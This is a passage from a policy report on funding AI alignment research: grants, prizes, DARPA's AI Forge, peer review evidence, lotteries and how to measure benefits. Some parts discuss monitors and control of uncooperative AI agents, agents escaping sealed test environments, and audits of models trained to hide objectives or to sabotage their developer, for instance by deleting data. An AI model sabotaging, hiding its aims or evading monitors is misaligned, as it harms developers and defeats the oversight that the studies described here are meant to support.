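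An in-house institute is strongest where government has access that others lack, or needs an answer quickly. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's former Chief Scientist, describes its work in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). Where developers have already deployed defences, such as safeguards against biological misuse, staff can try to break them. When the Institute began studying how to control AI systems that might not cooperate, no developer had deployed defences for this, so its researchers simulated some and attacked the simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors as defences of this kind. In his first few days, Irving also had to advise on the wording of an international agreement, which no grant-holder could have done that quickly.

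### DARPA and the Heilmeier questions

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military's agency for high-risk research, gives unusual power to its programme managers. It employs about 100 of them, usually for three to five years, and many come from universities and companies. A manager proposes a goal, pays several teams to pursue it in different ways, and can drop or expand a team without waiting for a review panel to agree. Britain's ARIA has a similar design.

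This arrangement suits ideas that divide experts, because a proposal needs the support of one manager instead of a majority. The result also depends heavily on whether the agency hired the right person. George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the mid-1970s, imposed some discipline by requiring every proposal to address a set of questions.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda for universities, includes the challenge of correcting an AI agent while it is working. Suppose a team asks for £2m to build a monitor that does this.

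| Heilmeier's question | The hypothetical team's answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Stop an AI agent before it does something its operator has forbidden |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Most monitors review actions afterwards, when the damage may be done |
| What is new, and why should it work? | The monitor reads the model's internal activity before each action; in a pilot it caught 60% of planted misbehaviour |
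| Who cares? | Banks and power companies that want to use agents, and the developers who sell to them |
| What are the risks? | Later models may not show the same warning signs; developers may refuse access |
| How much will it cost? | £2m, including £700,000 of computing |
| How long will it take? | 18 months |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | After nine months, catch 80% of planted misbehaviour with one false alarm per 1,000 actions; at the end, do the same on a model the team has never seen |

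The last answer would let a useless product pass, though it looks rigorous. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and one of them is forbidden. The monitor would catch 0.8 forbidden actions a day on average and raise about 100 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, and operators would soon switch the monitor off. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 125,000. A manager who knows how companies use agents would ask for that rate, and might then learn that the team does not know how to reach it.

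The questions work less well for theory. An economist who studies incentives for AI systems that can forget has no 18-month test of this kind, and will either make up a number or apply elsewhere if the agency insists on one. The manager could accept a different test, such as a proof that drops an unrealistic assumption, and ask two outside specialists whether the assumption mattered.

### Prizes

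A prize lets a government pay for success without knowing in advance who will succeed or how. In 2004 DARPA offered $1m to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed a stretch of the Mojave Desert fastest. No vehicle finished, so DARPA kept the money. In 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course and a Stanford team won $2m. Anyone could see whether a vehicle had finished, so the losers had little to dispute.

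Some alignment goals are nearly as easy to judge:

- finding a hidden objective that the sponsor has trained into a model, because the sponsor knows the answer;
- breaking a named safeguard, because the attack either works or it doesn't;
- proving a stated theorem, because software can check a proof written in the right form;
- stopping planted misbehaviour at a fixed false alarm rate, on models that entrants have not seen.

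Nobody can judge whether a prize entry would keep an AI system honest if the system were more capable than any person, because no such system is available for testing. The sponsor can test entries on a present-day substitute, but entrants will then design for the substitute. For example, a method that finds deception planted by engineers may miss deception that a model learned in ordinary training.

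Even a prize for proving a theorem covers only part of the work. Resolution, the non-profit that received $160m from Coefficient Giving, points out that AI models have begun to settle open mathematical problems, including a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. But it argues that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. A sponsor has to get the definitions right before announcing the prize, and it still has to pay the winner if the theorem turns out not to be useful for understanding real systems.

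Past AI safety prizes have mostly produced ideas and test material. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, invited proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model's answers to reflect the information it holds. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. The judges rewarded promising attempts, but no proposal solved the problem.

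The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched the same year, had a more measurable target. Entrants had to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The judges awarded 11 third prizes and no first or second prize. Researchers at Google then tried the 11 winning tasks on a larger model, and performance kept getting worse with size on only four of them. Any alignment prize judged on current models risks rewarding findings that do not hold for later ones.

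These contests cost little and introduced newcomers to the field, which may be reason enough to run them. A government should fund them for that benefit and not expect a £1m prize to produce a solution.

### Purchase commitments and computing

With an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if somebody makes it to a stated standard. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5bn in 2009 to top up what manufacturers would earn from selling pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. Companies already sold a vaccine of this type in rich countries, so the donors could specify what they wanted and be fairly sure somebody could make it.

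Alignment research rarely produces a product that a government can buy. The closest equivalent is the AI that government departments use themselves. A department could promise to buy only AI agents that stay inside a sealed test environment while skilled attackers try to get them out. The order would have to be large enough to justify the developer's cost of passing the test. If a developer makes a 30% profit on sales, a £50m order earns it £15m in profit, which is too little to persuade it to spend £20m on passing. Several governments could combine their orders, but they would first have to agree on the test.

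Grants also cannot always get researchers access to the models they need. Resolution expects developers to keep some of their best models from general release for long periods, and perhaps to refuse them to any outside group without strong security. A grant would not help a university team that is refused access, but a government might be able to help by negotiating access for many teams at once and providing a secure place to work. Companies could still withdraw access from researchers who find something embarrassing, so the government should get the terms in writing before it awards grants that depend on that access.

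### American programmes since 2023

The United States has tried conventional grants and is now trying a mix of instruments. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university science, opened a $20m competition with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered up to $800,000 over three years for smaller projects and up to $1.5m over four years for larger ones, with about nine awards a year for two years.

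Its rules addressed two of the problems that make this research hard to fund. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, which kept out much of the work companies would do anyway. It also returned larger proposals unread unless they included an experiment on a real system that learns from data. Employees of the philanthropic partners could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. NSF later announced $10.9m in awards, and the competition has since closed.

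The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA, working with NSF and the government's AI testing centre, to lead a new programme on interpretability, control of AI systems and robustness against attack. It also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. The programme became AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced in 2026. They drew up 15 research challenges after a January workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They plan to revise the challenges every six months.

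AI Forge combines grants with access to companies' models and computing. It has a DARPA programme manager, Matthew Marge, but he has less freedom than DARPA programme managers usually do. According to NSF, a forum of universities, companies and government will fund, guide and manage the projects, and a non-profit will administer the forum. Companies on the forum can say which results they would use and provide models to test them on. But they are less likely to favour a project that might show their own products to be unsafe. The challenges were also chosen by consensus, so the programme may miss unpopular ideas that a manager with more freedom could have backed.

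A DARPA notice to universities (2026) describes projects of $750,000 to $3m lasting up to a year. That is enough for an experiment on current models, but a year is very short for theory, and a university can hardly take on a doctoral student for it. The 2023 competition gave researchers three or four times as long, but it excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers, which is now one of AI Forge's three areas.

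*Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, an official statement reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, puts funding for AI Forge at $40m, which would pay for between 13 and 53 projects. The forum was due to start in summer 2026. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its notice, but in late October it still described the forum as something it would set up, and its programme page listed no awards. Fifteen months after the Action Plan, the main American programme had therefore produced a research agenda and a list of interested universities, but had announced no research grants.

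### One large organisation or many grants

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $351m to AI safety and security in 2025 and expects to pass $1bn in 2026. The $160m that Resolution received would pay for roughly 265 projects at the average size of an Alignment Project grant, about £450,000.

Resolution's founders argue that their research areas need each other. For example, a theorist may prove that honesty is the best strategy in a debate between AI systems, but the proof is useless if practical training never leads the systems to that strategy. People who study how models learn would need to investigate whether it does. If very powerful AI is a few years away, groups in different organisations that exchange ideas every six months will do so only a handful of times. A larger organisation can also share the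 cost of the security that developers may require, and of the engineering needed to automate research.

Suppose six teams each have a 20% chance of producing half of a working method, and any two halves can be combined into a complete method. The chance that at least two teams succeed is 34%. If all six worked in a single organisation, they would always combine their halves, but assume the organisation has a 30% chance of collapsing, perhaps because its leader leaves or its only funder withdraws. Its overall chance of producing a complete method is then 24%. Separate teams would match that only if they found and combined each other's halves 70% of the time.

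Now suppose each team is looking for a complete method, with a 5% chance of finding one. Separate grants produce at least one method 26% of the time, compared with 19% for the single organisation, because the teams have nothing to combine and the organisation could still collapse. So a funder should ask applicants proposing a large organisation for examples of one team's result changing what another team did. Resolution can point to some joint work between its two founding groups, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Team and Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how models learn, but this evidence is early and comes from the people who wanted the grant.

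Resolution's founders plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. They admit that experienced researchers are already scarce, so they may take people whom smaller groups need. They do not plan to train researchers who need much supervision. They also worry that a big organisation drifts towards a single approach, which they believe has happened to safety research inside AI companies. To counter this, they give several research directors control over their own hiring and research direction, although all of them report to Irving. Resolution will use a small part of the grant to fund other people's work.

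A government would find this grant hard to copy. Coefficient Giving confirmed it in six weeks, less time than the Challenge Fund may take to decide on £200,000. A typical Coefficient Giving grant needs approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it, and the foundation took 12 days to approve $10m for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Ministers answer to parliaments and auditors for how they choose, so few would commit £120m to one new organisation so fast and with so few approvals. They could commit the first year's money quickly and make the rest depend on a fuller review. A government can also complement Resolution by funding what it does not, such as doctoral students and new groups with unfashionable ideas.

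### Staff who can judge the work

Several of Resolution's founders came from the British government. The launch announcement still lists Irving as Chief Scientist of the AI Security Institute, but he says he is leaving to start Resolution and will stay on only as an adviser. Coefficient Giving describes him as Resolution's leader. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau also came from the Alignment Team, and more colleagues are due to follow. That team ran the Alignment Project, so the Institute has lost some of the people who know most about why it chose those 60 projects.

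Its management has also changed. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in autumn 2025 (Hersey, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*). Henry de Zoete replaced him in August 2026 (UKTN, 2026, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*). A month later, the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung would step back from her full-time post as Chief Technology Officer but stay on as vice-chair (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). The Institute's new £120m may help it to recruit, but a grant-holder who started in early 2026 could easily have no senior contact left from the time of the award.

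The American testing centre is in a worse position. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing research. Two former officials told the news agency that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April, and his successor resigned after about three months. AI Forge relies on this centre for technical guidance.

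Pay is part of the problem. Resolution offers salaries well above those in universities and charities, and AI companies also offer shares. Governments can offer access to ministers and the chance to turn research directly into policy, both of which Irving values. He also says that the Institute's successes earned it more freedom from normal government procedures. These attractions helped to recruit him, though he stayed only about two years and says he left for family reasons.

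Conflicts of interest further limit the choice of people, because many of the best-qualified have worked for an AI company or may soon do so. Collin Burns was dismissed as director in April after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. In Britain, Matt Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair over a role at Anthropic, and Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that the chair of a parliamentary committee still had questions. A ban on anyone with industry experience would leave a government with few people able to assess a training method. A more practical rule would exclude them from decisions about a recent employer and set a waiting period before they can join a company whose work they have judged.

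Officials should also plan for staff to leave. If 40% of specialist staff go each year, the person who approved a three-year grant has a 22% chance of still being there when it ends. If two people know the project well, the chance that at least one remains is 39%. A written record of why the government chose the project, and what would count as failure, would still be available after both had left.

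More money does not remove the shortage of experts. Coefficient Giving has $1bn to give away and still names staff time as the main limit on its work. Prizes also require expertise, because somebody has to write the test, even though entrants do the research and the judges only have to check the result. An official without technical training would probably have missed the flaw in the hypothetical monitor's final exam. A government with only two or three experts would do better to have them choose a few long grants, or to pay into a fund run by a country with more staff.

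## Selecting projects

The Alignment Project funded 60 of the more than 800 applications it received in its first round. A fund with this many applicants needs a quick way to reject most of them and a more careful way to choose among the rest.

### The Alignment Project's first round

Applicants to the Alignment Project started with an expression of interest. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed them 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for deliverables and dates, and 200 for the budget. They also listed their five most relevant pieces of earlier work.

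Keeping this stage short saves researchers a lot of time. *On the Time Spent Preparing Grant Proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) estimated that Australian medical researchers spent about 34 working days on each full proposal. At that rate, 800 applicants would have spent about 120 working years, more than 90% of it on proposals that failed.

The Institute judged each application on five criteria:

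- relevance to the fund's objectives, with a well-defined problem;
- feasibility within the proposed time and budget;
- innovation, meaning more than an incremental improvement on existing work;
- actionability, which covers tangible outputs and a route to the people who would use them;
- the team's ability to deliver with the resources it requests.

Applications to the Alignment Project had to pass all five criteria, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). This rule is sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. Suppose a proposal deserves to pass on every criterion, and reviewers judge each one correctly 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the proposal has only a 59% chance of passing (0.9^5). The rule also disadvantages uneven proposals, because an outstanding idea can't make up for a doubtful plan.

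None of the five criteria directly covers how much harm a project could prevent, whether it would go ahead without the grant, or how much it might advance AI capabilities. The Institute did ask applicants to explain in the budget statement why they needed its money, and to declare any other funding for the project. This is a weaker test than that of the Challenge Fund, which asks for research that would not otherwise occur.

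The Institute's researchers, called research sponsors, reviewed the eligible applications, and the Institute shortlisted 101. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and applicants were due to hear the result only a week later. At full length, 800 expressions of interest come to nearly a million words. If ten sponsors had split the applications and spent 20 minutes on each one, they would have needed 27 hours apiece that week, and every application would have had only one reading.

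Each shortlisted team then had three or four weeks to improve its proposal with a sponsor, who advised on methods, risks and budget. This helps economists and mathematicians who have never written about AI safety, whom the fund wanted to attract. But a sponsor who has spent weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to succeed, so the Institute kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias".

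This separation came late in the process. About 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications had already been rejected, and the independent panel never saw them. A fund could ask outsiders to reread a random sample of its early rejections. If they would have shortlisted 5 out of 50, the fund probably missed about 70 good proposals among the 700, although with such a small sample the true number could be between about 20 and 150. The panel could also compare each original expression of interest with the final version, to see how much of the improvement came from the sponsor.

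Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the 101 full proposals. Each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own criteria, which may help unusual proposals. If five funders each have an independent 10% chance of liking an unusual proposal, there is a 41% chance that at least one will like it. But the published rules do not specify what happens when funders disagree about a proposal, or whether one funder can block a proposal.

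The Institute planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November 2025, at most ten weeks after the deadline. It announced the 60 grants on 19 February 2026, 23 weeks after the deadline. The successful teams may have heard earlier, since ministers presented the news at a summit in India. The fund had also grown by then from its original £15m, which would have paid for only about 33 projects at the average grant of about £450,000.

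The AI Security Institute received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winning projects come from eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Strong alignment groups are concentrated in a few countries, which may explain most of the difference. Success rates by country and institution would help show whether reviewers also favoured familiar applicants.

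The second round, planned for summer 2026, had not opened by mid-August. The UK AI Security Institute no longer expected to run one that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, but several of the fund's staff had left for Resolution, which may have contributed. The institute's *Blog* had listed no second round by late October.

Rejected applicants lost the most from this change. The Institute had told them they could revise their proposals and apply again in a later round. But it gave no individual feedback to the roughly 700 teams that missed the shortlist, and those teams now have no date for the next round.

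### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

The UK AI Security Institute used a different process for its earlier grants on society's resilience to AI failures, and describes that process in *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

| | Alignment Project | Systemic AI Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 800 | Over 300 |
| Who reviewed them first | The Institute's research sponsors | More than 150 external reviewers |
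| Shortlisted | 101 (13%) | 82 (27%) |
| Who assessed the shortlist | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | An external expert panel |
| Who decided | A selection board | The Institute |
| Funded | 60 (59% of the shortlist) | 20 (24% of the shortlist) |
| Usual maximum grant | £1m | £200,000 |
| From opening to announcement | 29 weeks | 24 weeks |

Two bodies within UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, led the review for the Systemic grants. Outside reviewers read every application before the Institute chose from the shortlist. If each application received three reviews, each of the 150 reviewers would have written about six, which is a reasonable load.

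Somebody has to look at the whole portfolio to avoid funding several versions of the same idea, and the Institute can do this if it makes the final choice. This arrangement also lets officials overrule the panel, so a fund that works this way should record the panel's ranking and give a reason whenever it departs from that ranking.

The Alignment Project involves outsiders at a stage where they have less to decide. If two panels each picked 60 of 101 proposals at random, they would agree on 36 on average. The fund would need two panels to agree on many more than 36 to show that its assessment improves on random selection.

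### How far reviewers agree

Economists and sociologists have tested peer review by sending the same proposals to different reviewers. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) did this with 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, about half of which had won funding. The new reviewers' scores would have reversed the decision for roughly a quarter of the proposals, compared with half if the decisions had been made by tossing a coin.

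Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement in *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*. They asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 cancer research proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two scores for the same proposal were no closer, on average, than two scores for different proposals.

However, all 25 proposals had eventually won funding, so reviewers had few weak ones to agree about. *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows that measured agreement can fall to almost nothing among the best proposals even when reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range. Reviewers can therefore be useful for rejecting weak proposals but poor at ranking strong ones. The Alignment Project's final panel had the harder job of ranking strong proposals, because it saw only the top eighth of applications,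 after a sponsor had helped to fix their obvious faults.

Disagreement between reviewers matters most for proposals near the funding cut-off. In *Funding Grant Proposals for Scientific Research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) studied 2,705 proposals to Australia's main medical research funder. They repeatedly redrew the panel members' scores at random, as if slightly different people had attended, and recorded which proposals would have been funded each time. About 9% were always funded and 61% never were. The other 29% were funded in some draws but not others, and they included more than half of the proposals that had actually been funded.

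Adding reviewers reduces this noise, but slowly. Suppose a fifth of the variation in single reviewers' scores reflects real differences between proposals, and the rest comes from the reviewers. With three reviewers per proposal, 43% of the variation in average scores reflects real differences. Reaching 80% takes 16 reviewers.

In a related paper, Pier and colleagues studied the meetings of four panels and found that discussion, which looks like a cheaper remedy, increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. Members of a panel may agree simply because they followed the most persuasive person in the room.

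### What the scores predict

Reviewers may disagree a good deal and still identify better research on average. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After controlling for applicants' past records and institutions, they found that a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents.

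Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed part of the same data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*. They found that among projects scoring in the best 20%, the scores barely distinguished the productive ones from the others. Modern funders rarely consider projects far below the top 20%, so they most need the scores to distinguish between projects within this range.

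The results are only a guide for alignment research, because they measure publications, citations and patents. A funder mainly wants to know whether developers will use a method and whether it will work on later models, and nobody has shown that reviewers can predict either.

Reviewers also tend to mark down unusual ideas. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at a leading American medical school in which 142 researchers each scored 15 anonymised proposals from a pool of 150. The experiment measured novelty by whether a proposal combined medical concepts that no earlier paper had combined. The most novel proposals received lower scores, as did proposals close to the reviewer's own specialty.

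A project that will probably fail can still be the better choice, so a higher risk of failure doesn't necessarily justify the lower scores given to novel proposals. A proposal with a 10% chance of producing something worth £50m is worth £5m on average, while one with a 60% chance of producing something worth £5m is worth £3m. A reviewer who is asked whether a proposal is feasible will prefer the second because it is more likely to succeed.

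Sharing scores can make a panel even more cautious. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) had 369 reviewers assess 97 proposals, then showed them scores attributed to other reviewers. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. One critic therefore has more influence than one enthusiast, which is a problem for a fund that wants ideas from outside the field.

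### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder chooses at random among some or all of the others. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which fund unconventional research. Every proposal that reviewers judge viable and potentially transformative enters the lottery.

Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants for Explorer Grants in *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding*. Of the 126 who replied, 63% thought a lottery acceptable for these grants, but only 40% supported one for other grants. Support was higher among applicants who had won funding. Most respondents said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. About 60% of those invited did not reply, and they may have had different views.

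The Swiss National Science Foundation limits random draws to proposals near the funding line. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2022) describes a statistical model that estimates each proposal's rank and the uncertainty around it, adjusting for strict and generous reviewers. The foundation uses reviewers' scores to decide on proposals that are clearly above or below the line, and can enter the rest in a draw.

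In 2022, the British Academy began a trial of a lottery for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences. It reported that awards then went to a wider range of institutions and to more scholars from ethnic minorities than in earlier years. Different people had applied in those years, so the lottery may not have caused all of the change.

These trials mostly show that lotteries are workable and that many applicants tolerate them. Little evidence exists on whether projects chosen by lottery produce better or worse research than those a panel would have chosen. The likely loss is small if the draw covers only close cases. Suppose 20 proposals compete for ten grants, and the ten with higher scores are really worth 5% more on average than the other ten. Drawing at random would then lose, on average, about 2.5% of the value of funding the ten higher-scoring proposals.

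In return, the funder gets a fair comparison between teams that won money and teams that did not. Because only chance separates the two groups, this is the best evidence it can have on whether its grants lead to research that would not otherwise happen. One round will rarely be enough. If seven of ten winners complete the research and four of ten losers do so without the grant, the difference could easily be luck. The same proportions over five rounds, with 50 teams in each group, would almost certainly not be.

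Chance already settles many of these funding decisions through the choice of reviewers, but a minister may still dislike telling a newspaper that a lottery decided who would work on a national security problem. A lottery is a bad idea where reviewers have good information, and it should only include proposals they would have been content to fund.

### Conflicts of interest

A draw also protects the closest decisions from favouritism, a particular concern in alignment because AI companies help fund the research.

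OpenAI has said that its funding "does not create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The £5.6m is enough for about 12 average grants, and OpenAI says it simply allows more of the projects that have passed review to go ahead.

This is plausible for the first round, because the Institute had planned to finish choosing projects in November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its grant. But Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the fund from the start, and the rules allow any funder to score proposals. A company that scores proposals has some influence over which are chosen, even if it scores them well.

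An auditor could check OpenAI's claim against the fund's records. The most useful record would be a dated ranking of the proposals from before OpenAI's money arrived. If the extra grants went to the next proposals on that list, OpenAI's money did not change the order. The auditor would also need each funder's scores, a list of which funder paid for which project, and the reasons for any change to the ranking.

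Success rates are weaker evidence of bias. Suppose 20 of the 101 shortlisted projects would test the backers' own products, and the fund chose eight of them, compared with 52 of the other 81. A panel that ignored whose products a project tested would choose eight or fewer about 4% of the time. That result would justify an investigation but not prove bias. The figures would also exclude researchers who never proposed such a project because they expected the sponsors to dislike it.

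Individual experts have conflicts too. Computer Weekly lists Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter as members of the fund's advisory board. Bengio's LawZero won a grant, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. The published selection rules do not mention a role for the advisory board, and there is no evidence that either man influenced a decision. The Institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards. It could remove most of the doubt by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

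The field is so small that funders can rarely exclude every reviewer with a conflict of interest. Suppose only 12 people in the world can judge a proposal in depth. Three of them wrote it, five others have published with those three, and two more have applied for the same money. That leaves two reviewers, and the applicants can probably guess who they are.

Excluding reviewers also loses their expertise. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied how NIH panels treated applicants whose work their members had cited. The panels favoured these applicants, but they were also better at telling which of them had good projects. On balance, the expertise tended to improve decisions more than the bias harmed them. Boudreau and colleagues, by contrast, found that reviewers were harsher on work close to their own. The reviewers in that study did not know who the applicants were, which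 may explain the difference.

A sensible compromise is to let connected specialists answer written questions, such as whether a proof has a known gap or another team has already tried the method. Reviewers from neighbouring subjects, not the specialists, would then score the proposal using those answers.

### A scoring procedure

The following procedure is for a hypothetical fund with 40 full proposals and enough money for 16. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on alignment research, but most of the steps follow from the evidence above.

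1. Record conflicts before anyone reads a proposal. Anyone who has worked with the applicants in the past three years, or is competing for the same money, may answer factual questions but not give scores.

2. Have five reviewers assess each proposal alone. They should give separate figures for importance, the chance that the research succeeds, the chance that developers adopt the result, and additionality. Importance can be 1, 3, 10 or 30, so that a project with ten times the potential benefit gets ten times the score. The other three are percentages. A specialist should check separately for capability spillover.

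3. Ask each reviewer for two forecasts that someone can later check. One could be the chance that the team will publish, by the end of 2028, a detector that finds 80% of planted deceptions in a model it has not seen. The other could be the chance that the team will do most of the work within two years if the fund turns it down. The fund can check the first against the projects it supports and the second against those it rejects, and learn which reviewers to rely on.

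4. Hold a Delphi-style second round in which reviewers see one another's reasons, and keep both sets of scores and the explanation for any change.

5. Take the median of the five reviewers' figures on each question, multiply the four medians together and divide by the cost. A £400,000 proposal with an importance of 10, a 20% chance of success, a 30% chance of adoption and 50% additionality scores 0.3, or 0.75 per £1m. A £200,000 proposal with an importance of 3, a 50% chance of success, a 40% chance of adoption and 40% additionality scores 0.24, or 1.2 per £1m, and ranks higher.

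6. Reserve three of the 16 grants for high-variance proposals, which will probably fail but would be very valuable if they worked. Medians hide such proposals when only one or two reviewers see the potential. Each reviewer may nominate one proposal per round and must explain in writing what the others have missed. The other reviewers can block it only by showing a factual error or a serious spillover. If more than three nominations survive, the fund draws lots.

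7. Find the lottery band by testing how much the ranking of the other proposals depends on who reviewed them. For each proposal, a computer picks five reviews at random from the five it received, so that some count twice and others not at all, and then recalculates the ranking. It repeats this 1,000 times. Proposals that win in at least 80% of the runs receive grants, and those that win in fewer than 20% do not. The rest enter the draw.

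Suppose eight proposals win outright, 12 fall in the band and 17 are clearly below it. Three grants go to high-variance proposals, so the 12 enter a draw for the remaining five. The fund should decide before the draw how to handle projects that share an assumption, for example by allowing at most two interpretability projects to win. Otherwise, the draw could unbalance the portfolio.

Rejected applicants should receive their five sets of scores and the reviewers' reasons. This takes almost no extra work, since the reviewers have already written them, and a team that lost in the draw would learn that its proposal was good enough to fund.

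If each review takes three hours, the 200 reviews of the 40 proposals will take 600 hours. At £100 an hour, this would cost £60,000, less than 1% of the £7.2m cost of 16 average Alignment Project grants.

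## Measuring research that may never be tested in deployment

A few years after a funder chooses its projects, a parliamentary committee will want to know what the money achieved. For alignment research, the answer may be that no disaster happened. Suppose a grant produced a training method that stops AI agents from deceiving the people who check their work, and ten years later nobody has suffered from such deception. There are four possible explanations for this outcome.

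| What happened | Evidence for it | What the research was worth |
|---|---|---|
| Models never became deceptive | Repeated searches find no deception in models trained without the method | Insurance, while the danger was plausible |
| Developers never adopted the method | Developers' accounts of how they train models | Insurance, if they could still have adopted it in time |
| Developers used it, but nothing would have gone wrong | Models trained without it behave just as well | Insurance, less the cost of using it |
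| It prevented a harm that nobody saw | Models trained without it deceive their checkers | The harm avoided |

If developers used the method, it is hard to tell whether it prevented anything. A monitor that blocks forbidden actions can record each one. A training method that prevents deception leaves no such record, because the deception never appears. A developer could train a small copy of its model without the method and compare the two, but the small copy may not be capable enough to deceive anyone, and few developers would pay to train a full-sized copy for this comparison.

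### The National Research Council's benefit matrix

Energy researchers often finish a technology that nobody uses because oil stays cheap. The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), a review of the US Department of Energy's past research, introduced a matrix that gives such work some credit.

The matrix has three rows, for economic, environmental and security benefits. Security benefits are changes in the chance or severity of abnormal events, such as a sudden jump in the price of oil. The three columns depend on whether researchers finished the technology and whether economic conditions and policy favour its use:

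- Realised benefits come from finished technology that people use, or soon will, under present conditions.
- Option benefits come from finished technology that people would use only if conditions changed in some plausible way. One process for turning coal into liquid fuel belonged here, because it might pay if oil stayed well above $30 or $40 a barrel.
- Knowledge benefits cover everything else, including unfinished and failed projects.

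The committee measured benefits against the next-best alternative. It also assumed, with rare exceptions, that without the department somebody else would have developed the same technology five years later.

It applied the matrix to 39 case studies. The energy efficiency programmes it reviewed had produced about $30bn in realised economic benefits, while the department had spent about $7bn on all its efficiency research. Most of the $30bn came from three modest projects on buildings. An evaluator who picked five of the 17 efficiency cases at random would have had about a one in three chance of missing all three. Fossil fuel research returned $3.4bn on $6bn between 1978 and 1986, and then $7.4bn on $4.5bn up to 2000.

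In this matrix, a finished alignment method has an option benefit if nobody uses it or if it guards against a danger that has not yet arisen. A method that developers use has a realised security benefit even if nothing would have gone wrong without it, because a lower chance of harm counts as a benefit in itself. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate how far the method lowered the risk, but doesn't need to prove that it prevented a particular disaster.

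The matrix suits alignment research less well when assessors have to decide which work is finished. No method is finished for models that don't exist yet, so a strict assessor could put almost every alignment method under knowledge, the column the National Research Council considers hardest to evaluate. It is more practical to state which models a method works on and treat its use on later models as unfinished research.

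### Alignment audits in the matrix

An alignment audit is a search for hidden aims or bad behaviour in a model, usually before its release. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind exercise from March 2025 in which three of the four teams found the model's hidden aim.

Anthropic went on to audit at least four new models before their release, and cited the audits in a risk report as evidence that its models were unlikely to sabotage the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether such audits could detect a model trained to commit sabotage. The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. A researcher who does similar work in the company's real audits had two hours to identify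 the saboteurs, with help from an automated agent that had generated about 2,100 test conversations.

He labelled all five models correctly. Someone guessing would manage this one time in 32, or one time in ten if told that there were three saboteurs. Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three. It had flagged damning conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged scores across thousands of conversations.

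Three out of three is a small sample. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row 5% of the time. The saboteurs also were not trained to hide what they did, so the result does not apply to models that conceal their aims.

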